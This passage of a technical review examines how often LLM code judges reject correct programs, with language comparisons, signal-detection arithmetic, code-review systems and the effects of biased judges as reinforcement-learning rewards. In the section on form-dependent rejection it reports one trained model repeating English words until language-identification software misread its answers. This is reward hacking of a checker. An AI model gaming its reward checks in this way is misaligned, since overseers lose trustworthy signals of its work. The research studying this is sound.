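The buggy HumanEval functions that Jin and Chen used also had planted bugs, so judges may accept real bugs more often than the study's figures suggest. The study's false rejection rates don't depend on the type of bug, because the judge sees each correct program on its own.

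Mahmud's comparison also shows how much verdicts vary between runs. The judges saw the same 42 correct modules in both rounds, with the same specifications and prompt. Their combined false rejection rate barely changed, from 22.0% to 20.6%, but o4-mini rejected six modules in one round and three in the other. On a set this small, a difference of a few points between two judges may be due to this variation alone.

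### Is the language to blame, or the difficulty?

Mahmud didn't include a matched set of ordinary software tasks, so a high false rejection rate in Verilog could come from the judge's unfamiliarity with the language, from the difficulty of reasoning about timing and bits, or from a tendency to reject code in any language.

Comparisons with other studies don't suggest that judges are especially bad at Verilog. gpt-oss-120b rejected 14.9% of the correct Verilog modules, a little over half its rate on the easier C++ contest problems that Deng and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of the Verilog modules, less than half the rate of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, on the HumanEval functions that Jin and Chen used. The tasks and prompts differed, so these figures can't establish that Verilog is easier to judge, but they do suggest that the choice of task can matter more than the language.

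Mahmud's results also vary within Verilog, with the longer ChipBench designs drawing the most false rejections. The correct and buggy modules in that group average 49 lines, compared with 26 for most of the VerilogEval modules. The VerilogEval solutions may also have been in the models' training data, so the difference in false rejections could reflect length, familiarity or both.

The causes of rejection give a rough upper limit on how many rejections were due to Verilog itself. Jin and Chen found that invented requirements are common in Python too, so only the misapplied rules and the refusals of legal syntax could be specific to Verilog. These account for 53 of the 86 classified rejections, or 62%. But the 53 include five rejections of the module whose reference was wrong, and others in which the judge misread a truth table or a state code, a mistake it could make in any language.

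### Common languages compared

Judges seem to differ little across common languages. Moon and colleagues measured how much their six superficial changes shifted judges' accuracy in either direction. The average shift was 7.4 percentage points for C++, 7.7 for Go, 7.8 for Java and JavaScript, and 8.0 for Python. These figures measure sensitivity to the changes, not the rate of false rejection, and the researchers say they didn't study language-specific quirks.

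Their figures for the unaltered programs are more useful here. For four of the judges, the table gives the percentage of correct programs each one rejected, with *d′* in brackets. *d′* measures how well a judge tells correct programs from buggy ones, and is calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | C++ | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 (1.47) | 13.5 (1.44) | 15.3 (1.36) | 16.1 (1.16) |
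| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.0 (1.24) | 17.3 (1.50) | 20.3 (1.18) | 23.2 (1.02) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.8 (1.21) | 38.3 (1.33) | 35.8 (1.23) | 32.8 (1.06) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0 (0.88) | 45.2 (0.89) | 51.0 (0.95) | 51.5 (0.67) |

Each judge's false rejection rate varied by at most 6.5 points across the four languages, while the judges differed from one another by about 35 points. All four were worst at telling good programs from bad in JavaScript, but it is one of the most widely used languages, so rarity can't be the reason. The JavaScript set may have been harder, since Moon and colleagues chose the problems separately for each language and all four judges saw the same programs.

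In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, GPT-4 was nearly twice as likely to reject a correct function in Python as in Java. This larger difference goes against the idea that judges do worse in less common languages, but the tasks in the two languages were again different.

### Training a judge in one language

The most direct evidence that unfamiliarity matters comes from reward models, which read code and give it a score. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 of them on pairs of programs in eight languages. A model was right when it gave the better program the higher score. "Better" could mean correct, faster, lighter on memory, more readable or more secure, so the results don't measure correctness alone.

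Most of the models were about equally accurate across languages. The strongest existing one overall, Athene-RM-70B, judged 78.4% of the Python pairs and 86.4% of the Go pairs correctly, although Python is far more common. The Python set included many pairs that differed in speed, which existing models judge badly, so the lower Python score doesn't show that Python itself is harder.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model several times, each time on 50,000 pairs, changing only the languages of the pairs. The table gives its accuracy on seven of the eight languages.

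| Training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C | C++ | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 85.2% | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Python only | 86.0% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| Java only | 81.4% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 75.4% | 80.3% | 79.6% | 78.5% |

Training only on Python lowered the model's scores by 12 to 16 points in Java, Go, C, C++ and C#, but hardly at all in JavaScript. The Python-only model's scores range from 69.5% to 86.0% across languages, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all their training mixes. The underlying model, Qwen3, had probably seen plenty of code in all these languages and lacked only practice at judging it. A judge that had seen little code in a language might do even worse.

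Zhu and colleagues found that using their reward model to pick the best of eight answers helped in all five languages they tried. The gain was 4.1 points in Python, 8.0 in Java and 1.2 in JavaScript. The JavaScript gain is about two problems out of 164.

Neither experiment measured false rejection. A model that ranks pairs badly could be rejecting good programs or overrating bad ones.

### Rare languages

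There seem to be no published false rejection rates for Rust, Haskell, OCaml, Lua, COBOL or esoteric languages invented as puzzles or jokes, and the closest studies measure something else.

COBOL still runs many older business systems, but models see relatively little of it in training. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi et al., 2025) used 100 COBOL programs to test four judges that IBM had in production. The judges found only about 45% to 63% of the faults, and often missed omissions, such as the lack of a check that a file operation had succeeded. Every program contained deliberate errors, so the study could not measure how often judges reject correct code. It also estimated the number of faults by combining the judge's reports with a rule-based checker's findings, so any fault a judge invented counted as a real one it had caught. The results would therefore hide the invented complaints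 that lead to false rejections.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) examined agents that looked for bugs in code connecting Rust to C and C++ libraries. Almost all the bugs they reported were real. But an agent can stay silent when it is unsure, so it could still reject many correct programs if it had to give a verdict on every one, as a judge does.

There is much more evidence about how well models write code in rare languages than about how well they judge it. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 91% of the HumanEval problems in Python, 82% in Lua and 64% in Haskell, but only 13% in MoonBit and 8% in Gleam, which have almost no training material. *PROBE* (2026) found that small models fall further behind in Rust than large ones do, and that Rust had the highest share of programs that failed to compile.

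The drop is steepest in esoteric languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) includes Brainfuck, which has no named variables or functions, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. The best result in any of its five languages was 11.2%, while models solved all of the same 80 problems in Python. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) suggests that agents may do better by writing a program that generates the unfamiliar code. A judge that can only read code can't use this method, because it has to follow the finished Brainfuck itself.

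A model that can't write a language is probably a poor judge of code in that language, but it could err either by accepting buggy code or by rejecting correct code. As with obfuscated code, the kind of error may depend on which verdict the judge gives when it can't follow a program. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 both struggled with Verilog, but Llama accepted 26.3% of the buggy modules and GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8%.

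## Does rejecting less correct code mean missing more bugs?

A judge that rejects correct code less often will miss more bugs if it has only become more tolerant, but a judge that is better at telling correct code from buggy code can make fewer errors of both kinds. In Mahmud's Verilog test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each missed 4 of the 114 bugs, but GPT-5.4 rejected 33 of the 114 correct modules and Haiku rejected only 2.

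### Threshold and discrimination

As before, a judge's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it rejects a program, and *d′* measures how well it tells correct programs from buggy ones at any threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models, pairs *d′* with a measure of the threshold, called the criterion. For a judge of code, it is:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{share of buggy programs rejected}) + z(\text{share of correct programs rejected})\right]$$

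A *c* of zero means the judge makes both errors equally often. A negative value means it rejects on weak evidence, and a positive value means it lets doubtful programs pass. The table places some published pairs of error rates on this scale. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Judge and programs | Correct rejected | Buggy accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Verilog | 5.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 | −0.4 |
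| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verilog | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Verilog | 28.9% | 3.5% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1, Verilog | 58.8% | 1.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Verilog | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval, yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval, with explanation and repair | 36.0% | 0.6% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o, contest programs | 13.5% | 40.5% | 1.3 | +0.4 |

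Differences of a few tenths in *d′* mean little here, because several of these judges missed only one to four bugs, but the large differences are informative. GPT-5.4 is both stricter than Haiku and worse at telling correct modules from buggy ones. Under the bell-curve model behind *d′*, raising GPT-5.4's threshold for rejecting code until its false rejections fell to Haiku's 1.8% would reduce the share of bugs it catches from 96% to about 60%.

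Mahmud also calculated the effect of combining two judges' verdicts, which moves the threshold without changing either model. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone rejected six correct modules and missed one bug. Rejecting code only if both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku objected reduced the rejected correct modules to one but increased the missed bugs to four. The opposite rule, rejecting code if either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash objected, missed no bugs but rejected 16 correct modules.

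Prompts also mostly affect the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models' judgments in general, changed prompts in ways meant to bias the answer, for example by stating how common one answer was. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model wasn't already giving nearly the same answer every time, while *d′* shifted reliably in only three of them. Changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average and *d′* by 0.16. This fits Claude Sonnet 4.5's two rows above and means that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt.

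*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that a longer account of how a piece of work was done gives a model overseer more to check, and that the overseer treats whatever it can't confirm as a reason to reject. If so, the material under review could also move the threshold. Hard-to-follow code might have the same effect on a judge, though the hypothesis concerns accounts of work and not programs.

Engineers can set the threshold directly, by acting only on high-confidence rejections, only if the judge's reported confidence varies with the evidence. In Mahmud's test, the models that answered in under 100 tokens reported near-certainty while getting a sixth to a third of the modules wrong. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules, so a confidence cut-off would treat almost all of its verdicts the same way.

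### False alarms in a batch of 1,000 programs

In most benchmarks half the programs are buggy, but in ordinary use the share may be much lower, which leads to more false alarms, as in the first section's hypothetical batch. If 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy and GPT-5.4 and Haiku kept their Verilog error rates, each would catch about 96 of the bugs. GPT-5.4 would also reject 28.9% of the 900 correct programs, about 260 false alarms, while Haiku would reject 1.8%, about 16. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of buggy programs.

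| Buggy programs in 1,000 | Bugs caught by each | GPT-5.4: false alarms | GPT-5.4: rejections that are right | Haiku 5.5: false alarms | Haiku 5.5: rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 482 | 145 | 77% | 9 | 98% |
| 100 | 96 | 260 | 27% | 16 | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 287 | 3% | 17 | 36% |

When one program in ten has a bug, almost three in four of GPT-5.4's complaints are wrong, though it seems like a usable reviewer if you read only the benchmark's first row. Haiku's 1.8% false rejection rate is less certain than it looks because it rests on two rejected modules. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 6.2%, which would give 2 to 56 false alarms per 900 correct programs.

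The same arithmetic applies to stricter prompts. Jin and Chen's longest prompt made GPT-4o reject 77 more of the 164 correct HumanEval programs than the yes/no prompt did, and accept 4 fewer buggy ones. That is about 19 extra false rejections per extra bug caught when half the programs are buggy, and about 170 when one in ten is. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on how serious each kind of error is. A team that can't tolerate an accepted bug may want the strict prompt, while a team trying to avoid needless rework should choose one that rejects less correct code.

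The harm from a false rejection also depends on what happens next. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied generating solutions until one passes a check. In that setup a wrongly rejected program matters less, because the model can write another. If one in ten generated programs had a bug, about 0.5% of the programs GPT-5.4 accepts would be buggy, compared with about 0.4% of those Haiku accepts. With the stricter judge, the model would need about 1.6 attempts per accepted program instead of 1.1.

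Stroebl and colleagues mention a possible exception, a check that rejects every correct solution to a task, but say it's unclear whether this happens in practice. Unconventional code is the place to look for such cases. If the only solution fast enough for a problem uses an algorithm that the judge always rejects, more attempts won't produce a correct solution that the judge accepts.

### When is odd style evidence of a bug?

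The strongest argument for a judge's distrust of odd-looking code is that buggy code tends to look stranger than other code. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined about 8,300 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects, using a statistical model trained to predict code. The buggy lines were less predictable to the model than ordinary lines, and the repaired versions were more predictable than the buggy ones. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found bugs about as efficiently as using PMD or FindBugs, two established tools that search code for likely faults.

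Other evidence comes from "atoms of confusion", short, legal code patterns that programmers often misread. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 14 large C and C++ projects, in which bug-fixing changes were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove such a pattern. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites work on Java projects that links the patterns to bug-prone code. But the C and C++ projects, which include the Linux kernel, averaged one such pattern every 23 lines, so most of the patterns were evidently in code that worked.

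Stroebl and colleagues found a link between style and correctness in code written by models. They collected 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem from each model under each of four rules: use camelCase names (`wordCount`), use snake_case names (`word_count`), keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. Solutions that passed the benchmark's original tests but failed a much larger suite broke the rules more often than solutions that passed both. This was true for every model and all four rules.

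This is limited support for distrusting odd code, because the experiment measured how well the models followed instructions, and code can break an instruction without being odd. In one of the paper's examples, a function breaks the camelCase rule only because it has a variable called `str_num`, which is an ordinary Python name. Task difficulty may also explain part of the link, since wrong solutions are more common on hard problems, where a model may be more likely to forget a naming rule.

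Bayes' rule shows how much a judge could gain from a style cue. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20% of programs are buggy, and that odd style occurs in 30% of buggy programs and 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 programs, 200 are buggy and 60 of those look odd, while 800 are correct and 80 of those look odd. Then:

$$P(\text{buggy} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{60}{60+80} \approx 43\% \qquad P(\text{buggy} \mid \text{normal}) = \frac{140}{140+720} \approx 16\%$$

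An unconventional program is well over twice as likely to be buggy as a conventional one, so a judge that ignored style would discard evidence, even though most of the unconventional programs work.

### Who pays for the cue

Suppose a judge with a *d′* of 2, which is between the values for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 on Verilog, grades these 1,000 programs. It sets its threshold to make as few errors as possible, counting both kinds equally. It can use one threshold for all programs, or a lower one for odd programs and a higher one for normal programs. The bell-curve model gives the expected number of errors in each case.

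| Error | Judge ignores style | Judge uses style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct odd programs rejected (of 80) | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Correct normal programs rejected (of 720) | 32.5 | 24.8 |
| Buggy odd programs accepted (of 60) | 22.8 | 11.8 |
| Buggy normal programs accepted (of 140) | 53.1 | 59.9 |
| Total | 112.0 | 106.6 |

Using the cue reduces total errors by about five, with fewer false rejections and fewer missed bugs, so the judge looks better on overall rates. But the false rejection rate for correct but odd programs nearly triples, from 4.5% to 12.6%, while the rate for correct normal programs falls from 4.5% to 3.4%. The resulting gap is about 9 points, even though the judge reasons correctly about probabilities.

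Style mainly helps a judge that can't work out what a program does. With Haiku's *d′* of 3.9, the best thresholds for the same programs would give a rejection gap of only about 1 point.

Odd style also stops being a useful cue when it is no more common in buggy programs than in correct ones. This happens if a team runs every program through the same minifier, or if a good programmer likes terse code. In their experiment, Moon and colleagues deliberately gave random names to both correct and buggy programs, so the names carried no information about bugs.

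Conversely, buggy code may look perfectly normal, as Mahmud suspects of bugs written by models, and a judge that checks tidy code less carefully would miss more of them. It is also unknown how strongly odd style indicates a bug. In the invented figures, odd style is three times as common in buggy programs as in correct ones. If the ratio were only 1.25, an odd program would be buggy with probability 24%, barely above the 20% for programs in general. The studies above don't measure the ratio for unusual algorithms.

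### Bugs that people invent and bugs that people find

Two years before Mahmud's test, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found the same trade-off in CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors ranked its critiques, and OpenAI trained the model to produce critiques that would rank highly.

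The contractors had inserted bugs into much of the training code. They described each bug as if they had found it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues tested on some of these inserted bugs and on natural ones that a contractor had caught earlier in ordinary ChatGPT work. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, as one would expect, since a person had already found every natural bug in the test.

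This is the reverse of Mahmud's result, but Mahmud planted bugs by automatically changing one operator, while the contractors in the OpenAI study were trying to get bugs past a critic. So a detection rate measured on planted bugs may be too high or too low, depending on who planted them and how.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On natural bugs, contractors from the same pool preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But human critiques contained far fewer invented problems and trivial complaints.

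McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. To make this trade-off adjustable, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the best score, which combined a predicted human rating with a bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones.

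Two changes improved the trade-off itself. CriticGPT did better on both sides of the trade-off than a version of ChatGPT with similar amounts of training when tested on natural bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques also achieved a better trade-off than the model could alone at any setting, often by deleting comments.

All the test programs had known bugs, so the study can't give a false rejection rate. The nearest figure comes from ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed there was a problem in one, a second contractor agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors marked down only 6% of such answers. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's claims therefore exposed nothing serious, in answers where serious problems were rare.

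### Putting a price on a false alarm

McAleese and colleagues said they didn't know which balance between caught bugs and false claims was best. OpenAI's next account of code review answers with a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It comments on proposed code changes instead of ruling on whole programs, and it should make a comment only when the expected value is positive:

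$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is right, and *S* is the harm that a true finding prevents. *V* is the time someone spends checking the comment, whether or not it's right, and *F* is the extra damage from a false one. Solving for *p* gives the threshold. The reviewer should comment when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missed bug would take up 60 minutes later, a rejection takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The threshold is then 30/80, or 37.5%. If one program in ten has a bug, 27% of GPT-5.4's Verilog rejections would be right, and checking each one would lose about 8 minutes on average. For Haiku, 86% would be right, and checking each one would save about 39 minutes. If a missed bug took up 600 minutes, as a security hole easily might, the threshold would drop to about 5%, and GPT-5.4's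 rejections would also be worth checking.

Trębacz and colleagues don't discuss how the formula applies to unconventional code, which probably takes longer to check. If checking a comment on such code takes 40 minutes instead of 10, the threshold rises from 37.5% to 75%. Odd style may also make a bug more likely, which would lower the best threshold.

OpenAI chose precision, the share of comments that are right, over recall, the share of real bugs found. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so it no longer protects their code. They accept more false alarms, though, from checks that run during training. They also note that a comment can be technically correct and still not worth making, like one about a typo in a private research notebook.

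Instructions can change the balance between recall and precision. In a talk about the system described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that telling GPT-5 to list every issue it could find raised recall and lowered precision. Telling it to report only serious bugs that a developer would certainly fix lowered recall and raised precision.

A GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it see the whole code repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Special training for code review helped further. OpenAI tested repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence about judges that can't run code. In a separate test, extra thinking time mostly reduced false alarms, and even a small amount of thinking was enough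 to catch a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and they don't measure its false rejection rate. An author may ignore a correct comment because it is minor, or change correct code just to satisfy the reviewer.

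Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to rate the comments found it hard to tell which were correct in code they didn't maintain. Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong, until an hour of digging showed that the reviewer was right. Ruling out a false alarm about difficult code could take about as long.

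## What happens when such a judge supplies the reward in training?

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, its mistakes can change which programs a model learns to write. Simple mathematics predicts that random mistakes mostly slow learning, while a judge that rejects working code more often when it looks unusual will train the model to stop writing such code. In an experiment on arithmetic, models stopped using a form of answer that their checker rejected. Nobody seems to have looked for the same effect in a code model trained by a judge.

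In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's spread, so an update favors only attempts that scored above average. For code, the scores usually come from running tests, but a judge can replace the tests by awarding 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong".

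### Errors that have nothing to do with form

Suppose a judge's false rejection rate (FRR) is the same for every correct program, and its false acceptance rate (FAR) is the same for every buggy one. If *c* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a buggy one, the average reward is:

$$E[\text{reward}] = \text{FAR} + (1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}) \times c$$

A judge with an FRR of 30% and an FAR of 10% gives correct programs an average reward of 0.70 and buggy ones 0.10. A perfect judge would give 1 and 0. The gap, which equals 1 − FRR − FAR, shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct programs still earn more, so training pushes towards them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for checkers of mathematical answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

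1 − FAR − FRR is known as *J*. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how GRPO behaves when a checker's errors are random. The share of wrong answers shrinks if *J* is positive and grows if it is negative. They confirmed this change at zero by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks with randomly altered rewards. By their estimate, a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. On the unaltered contest programs that Moon and colleagues used, GPT-4o had a *J* of 0.46 and the smallest Llama model 0.11. By this analysis, training with the Llama model as judge would be very slow but would still reduce the share of wrong answers.

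Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can leave a model with a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, reports that in Rad and colleagues' code experiments the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 to 16.0 with a *J* of 0.3. Small error rates do less harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false rejections, and to 46.8 with 10% false acceptances.

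### When the false rejection rate depends on form

Now suppose the judge treats three types of program differently. These acceptance rates are invented:

- correct and conventional: 0.95
- correct but unconventional: 0.60
- buggy and conventional: 0.10

The rejection gap is 35 points. To see what it does, take a method called the natural policy gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO approximates it when training also penalises large moves away from the current model. If *p* is a type's share of the model's output and *a* is its acceptance rate, then after an amount of training *s*:

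$$\log\frac{p_1(s)}{p_2(s)} = \log\frac{p_1(0)}{p_2(0)} + s\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

The log ratio of any two types' frequencies grows at a constant rate proportional to the difference in their acceptance rates. Whether the programs work affects this ratio only through those rates. One unit of *s* is the amount of training that multiplies the ratio of an always-accepted type to a never-accepted one by about 2.7.

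The table starts with a model whose output is 50% correct conventional programs, 20% correct unconventional programs and 30% buggy programs. The last column shows what the unconventional share would be if the judge accepted both kinds of correct program 95% of the time.

| Training (*s*) | Correct conventional | Correct unconventional | Buggy | Correct programs rejected | Correct unconventional, even-handed judge |
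|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 10.8% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 28.4% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 28.6% |

Unconventional solutions nearly vanish, although they all work. A developer could easily miss this because accuracy after five units of training is almost the same as under the even-handed judge (99.2% of programs are correct, compared with 99.4%). The judge's overall false rejection rate also falls, from 15.0% to 5.4%, because the model has mostly stopped writing the unconventional programs that the judge wrongly rejects.

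The drift away from unconventional code may also start late. If the model begins with 20% correct conventional, 10% correct unconventional and 70% buggy programs, the unconventional share first rises to about 13%, because these programs still receive more reward than the average attempt. It falls only after most of the buggy programs have gone, so an early check would show unconventional code becoming more common.

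A 35-point gap is large. The random names that Moon and colleagues tested produced almost no gap for most judges, and a gap of zero produces no drift. A 5-point gap would take seven times as much training to have the same effect as a 35-point gap.

The derivation also treats the three types as independent, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rad and colleagues show that without the penalty on large moves, GRPO makes the most common type of correct answer crowd out the others, even if the checker is perfect. A loss of variety during training therefore doesn't prove that the judge is biased against unusual code. For that, a comparison run with an unbiased reward would have to lose less variety.

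### When bugs beat working code

Training favours a buggy type over a correct unconventional one if the judge accepts the bugs more often:

$$\text{FAR} + \text{FRR}_{\text{unconventional}} > 1$$

With an FAR of 10%, the judge would have to reject more than 90% of the correct unconventional programs to reward them less often than buggy ones. Some judges reject that many. The smallest Llama model in Moon and colleagues' study accepted about 10% of the ordinary buggy programs but only 4.5% of the correct programs with misleading comments. If it supplied the reward, training would favour a plain program with a bug over a working program with those comments.

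The condition is easier to meet for particular kinds of bugs. The 10% is an average, and a judge might accept 80% of code with one kind of bug, more than the 60% it accepts of correct unconventional code.

### When the only working solution is unusual

A model can easily replace an unconventional solution if it can also solve the task in the usual way. But sometimes it can't, because the usual algorithm is too slow or the model has only managed to get an unusual one right. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one correct unconventional program and seven buggy conventional ones, and the judge accepts 10% of the buggy programs. The table gives the chance of each result for three rates at which the judge accepts the correct program.

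| Attempts that get the reward | 95% | 60% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the working one | 45% | 29% | 0% |
| The working one and at least one buggy one | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| None | 2% | 19% | 48% |
| Only buggy ones | 3% | 21% | 52% |

If no attempt gets a reward, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If only buggy attempts get one, the update makes the working program less likely. When the judge accepts the working program 60% of the time, this happens in about one group in five, though over many groups the working program still becomes more likely relative to the buggy ones. When the judge never accepts it, every group that changes the model makes the working program less likely.

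Drift on other tasks can make this worse because the same model handles them all. Suppose an unusual algorithm is the only one that works for a task, and the model tries it 20% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has an 83% chance of including it at least once. If training on other tasks has cut the rate to 1.2%, as in the earlier table, that chance falls to 9%. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't recover a type of answer whose probability has reached zero, since the model never produces one to reward.

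Judges may also be least reliable on the hardest problems, where false rejections matter most. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that judged answers without a reference solution. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in contest code.

### Experiments with form-dependent rejection

In the closest test of the drift, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 3 7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could add a specific error to an otherwise perfect checker and follow its effect over 500 training steps.

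One checker rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula, which was the most common formatting pattern in a run with a perfect checker. Qwen and OLMo both learned to avoid the marker and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker. A harsher checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language-identification software misidentified the language. Learning was slower in both cases, but accuracy still improved.

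These results support the most relevant part of the derivation, that a model stops giving a form of correct answer when its checker rejects it. They also show that accuracy can recover completely while the form disappears, as predicted in the first table. The change would be much easier for a code model, which would only need to write more of the conventional code it already writes, not switch language.

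The experiment also differs from the case of a code judge in important ways. The checker's rules were absolute, while judges reject unconventional code only some of the time. A model can work out any sum in English or Chinese, but some programming tasks may need an unusual algorithm. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything in some subject area, training in that area can at best plateau.

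Errors that depend on an answer's form also occur naturally, and they have reduced the accuracy of trained models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A model trained with that checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second check accepted the wrongly rejected answers.

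They also mention AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its *J* is therefore about 0.59. If the rejections were random, training with it would be somewhat over half as fast as with a perfect checker. If they fell mainly on unusual solutions, training would also push the model being trained away from those solutions. We can't tell which is the case from the published rates.

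Mathematical corrections for noisy rewards don't solve this problem. Cai and colleagues propose a correction that requires only the false rejection rate. An accepted answer gets a weight equal to that rate, and a rejected answer gets the rate minus one. If the judge rejects 15% of correct programs, an accepted answer gets +0.15 and a rejected answer gets −0.85. Their tests on mathematics show benefits, even when the errors depend on format. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it.

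However, the correction uses a single rate for all answers. In the invented example, correct conventional programs would get an average weight of +0.10 and correct unconventional ones −0.25. The difference is still 0.35, so the drift continues. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors vary with the content of the answer. The gain in their tests must come from another effect, perhaps on how GRPO normalises the scores.

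### Wrong programs that always pass

A checker's wrong acceptance can also be persistent, so that it approves the same bad program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect a code model when the reward comes from test suites rather than a judge. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Two groups of five 400-step runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. One group received rewards from the original test suites, which have about three tests per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang scored both groups on new tasks with the larger suites.

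Rewards from the original tests were 8.37 points higher than results on the larger suites justified. But on the new tasks, the models trained on the weak tests were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded but the larger suites had rejected, and confirmed a bug in 47.57% of them. Some of the others may have been working code.

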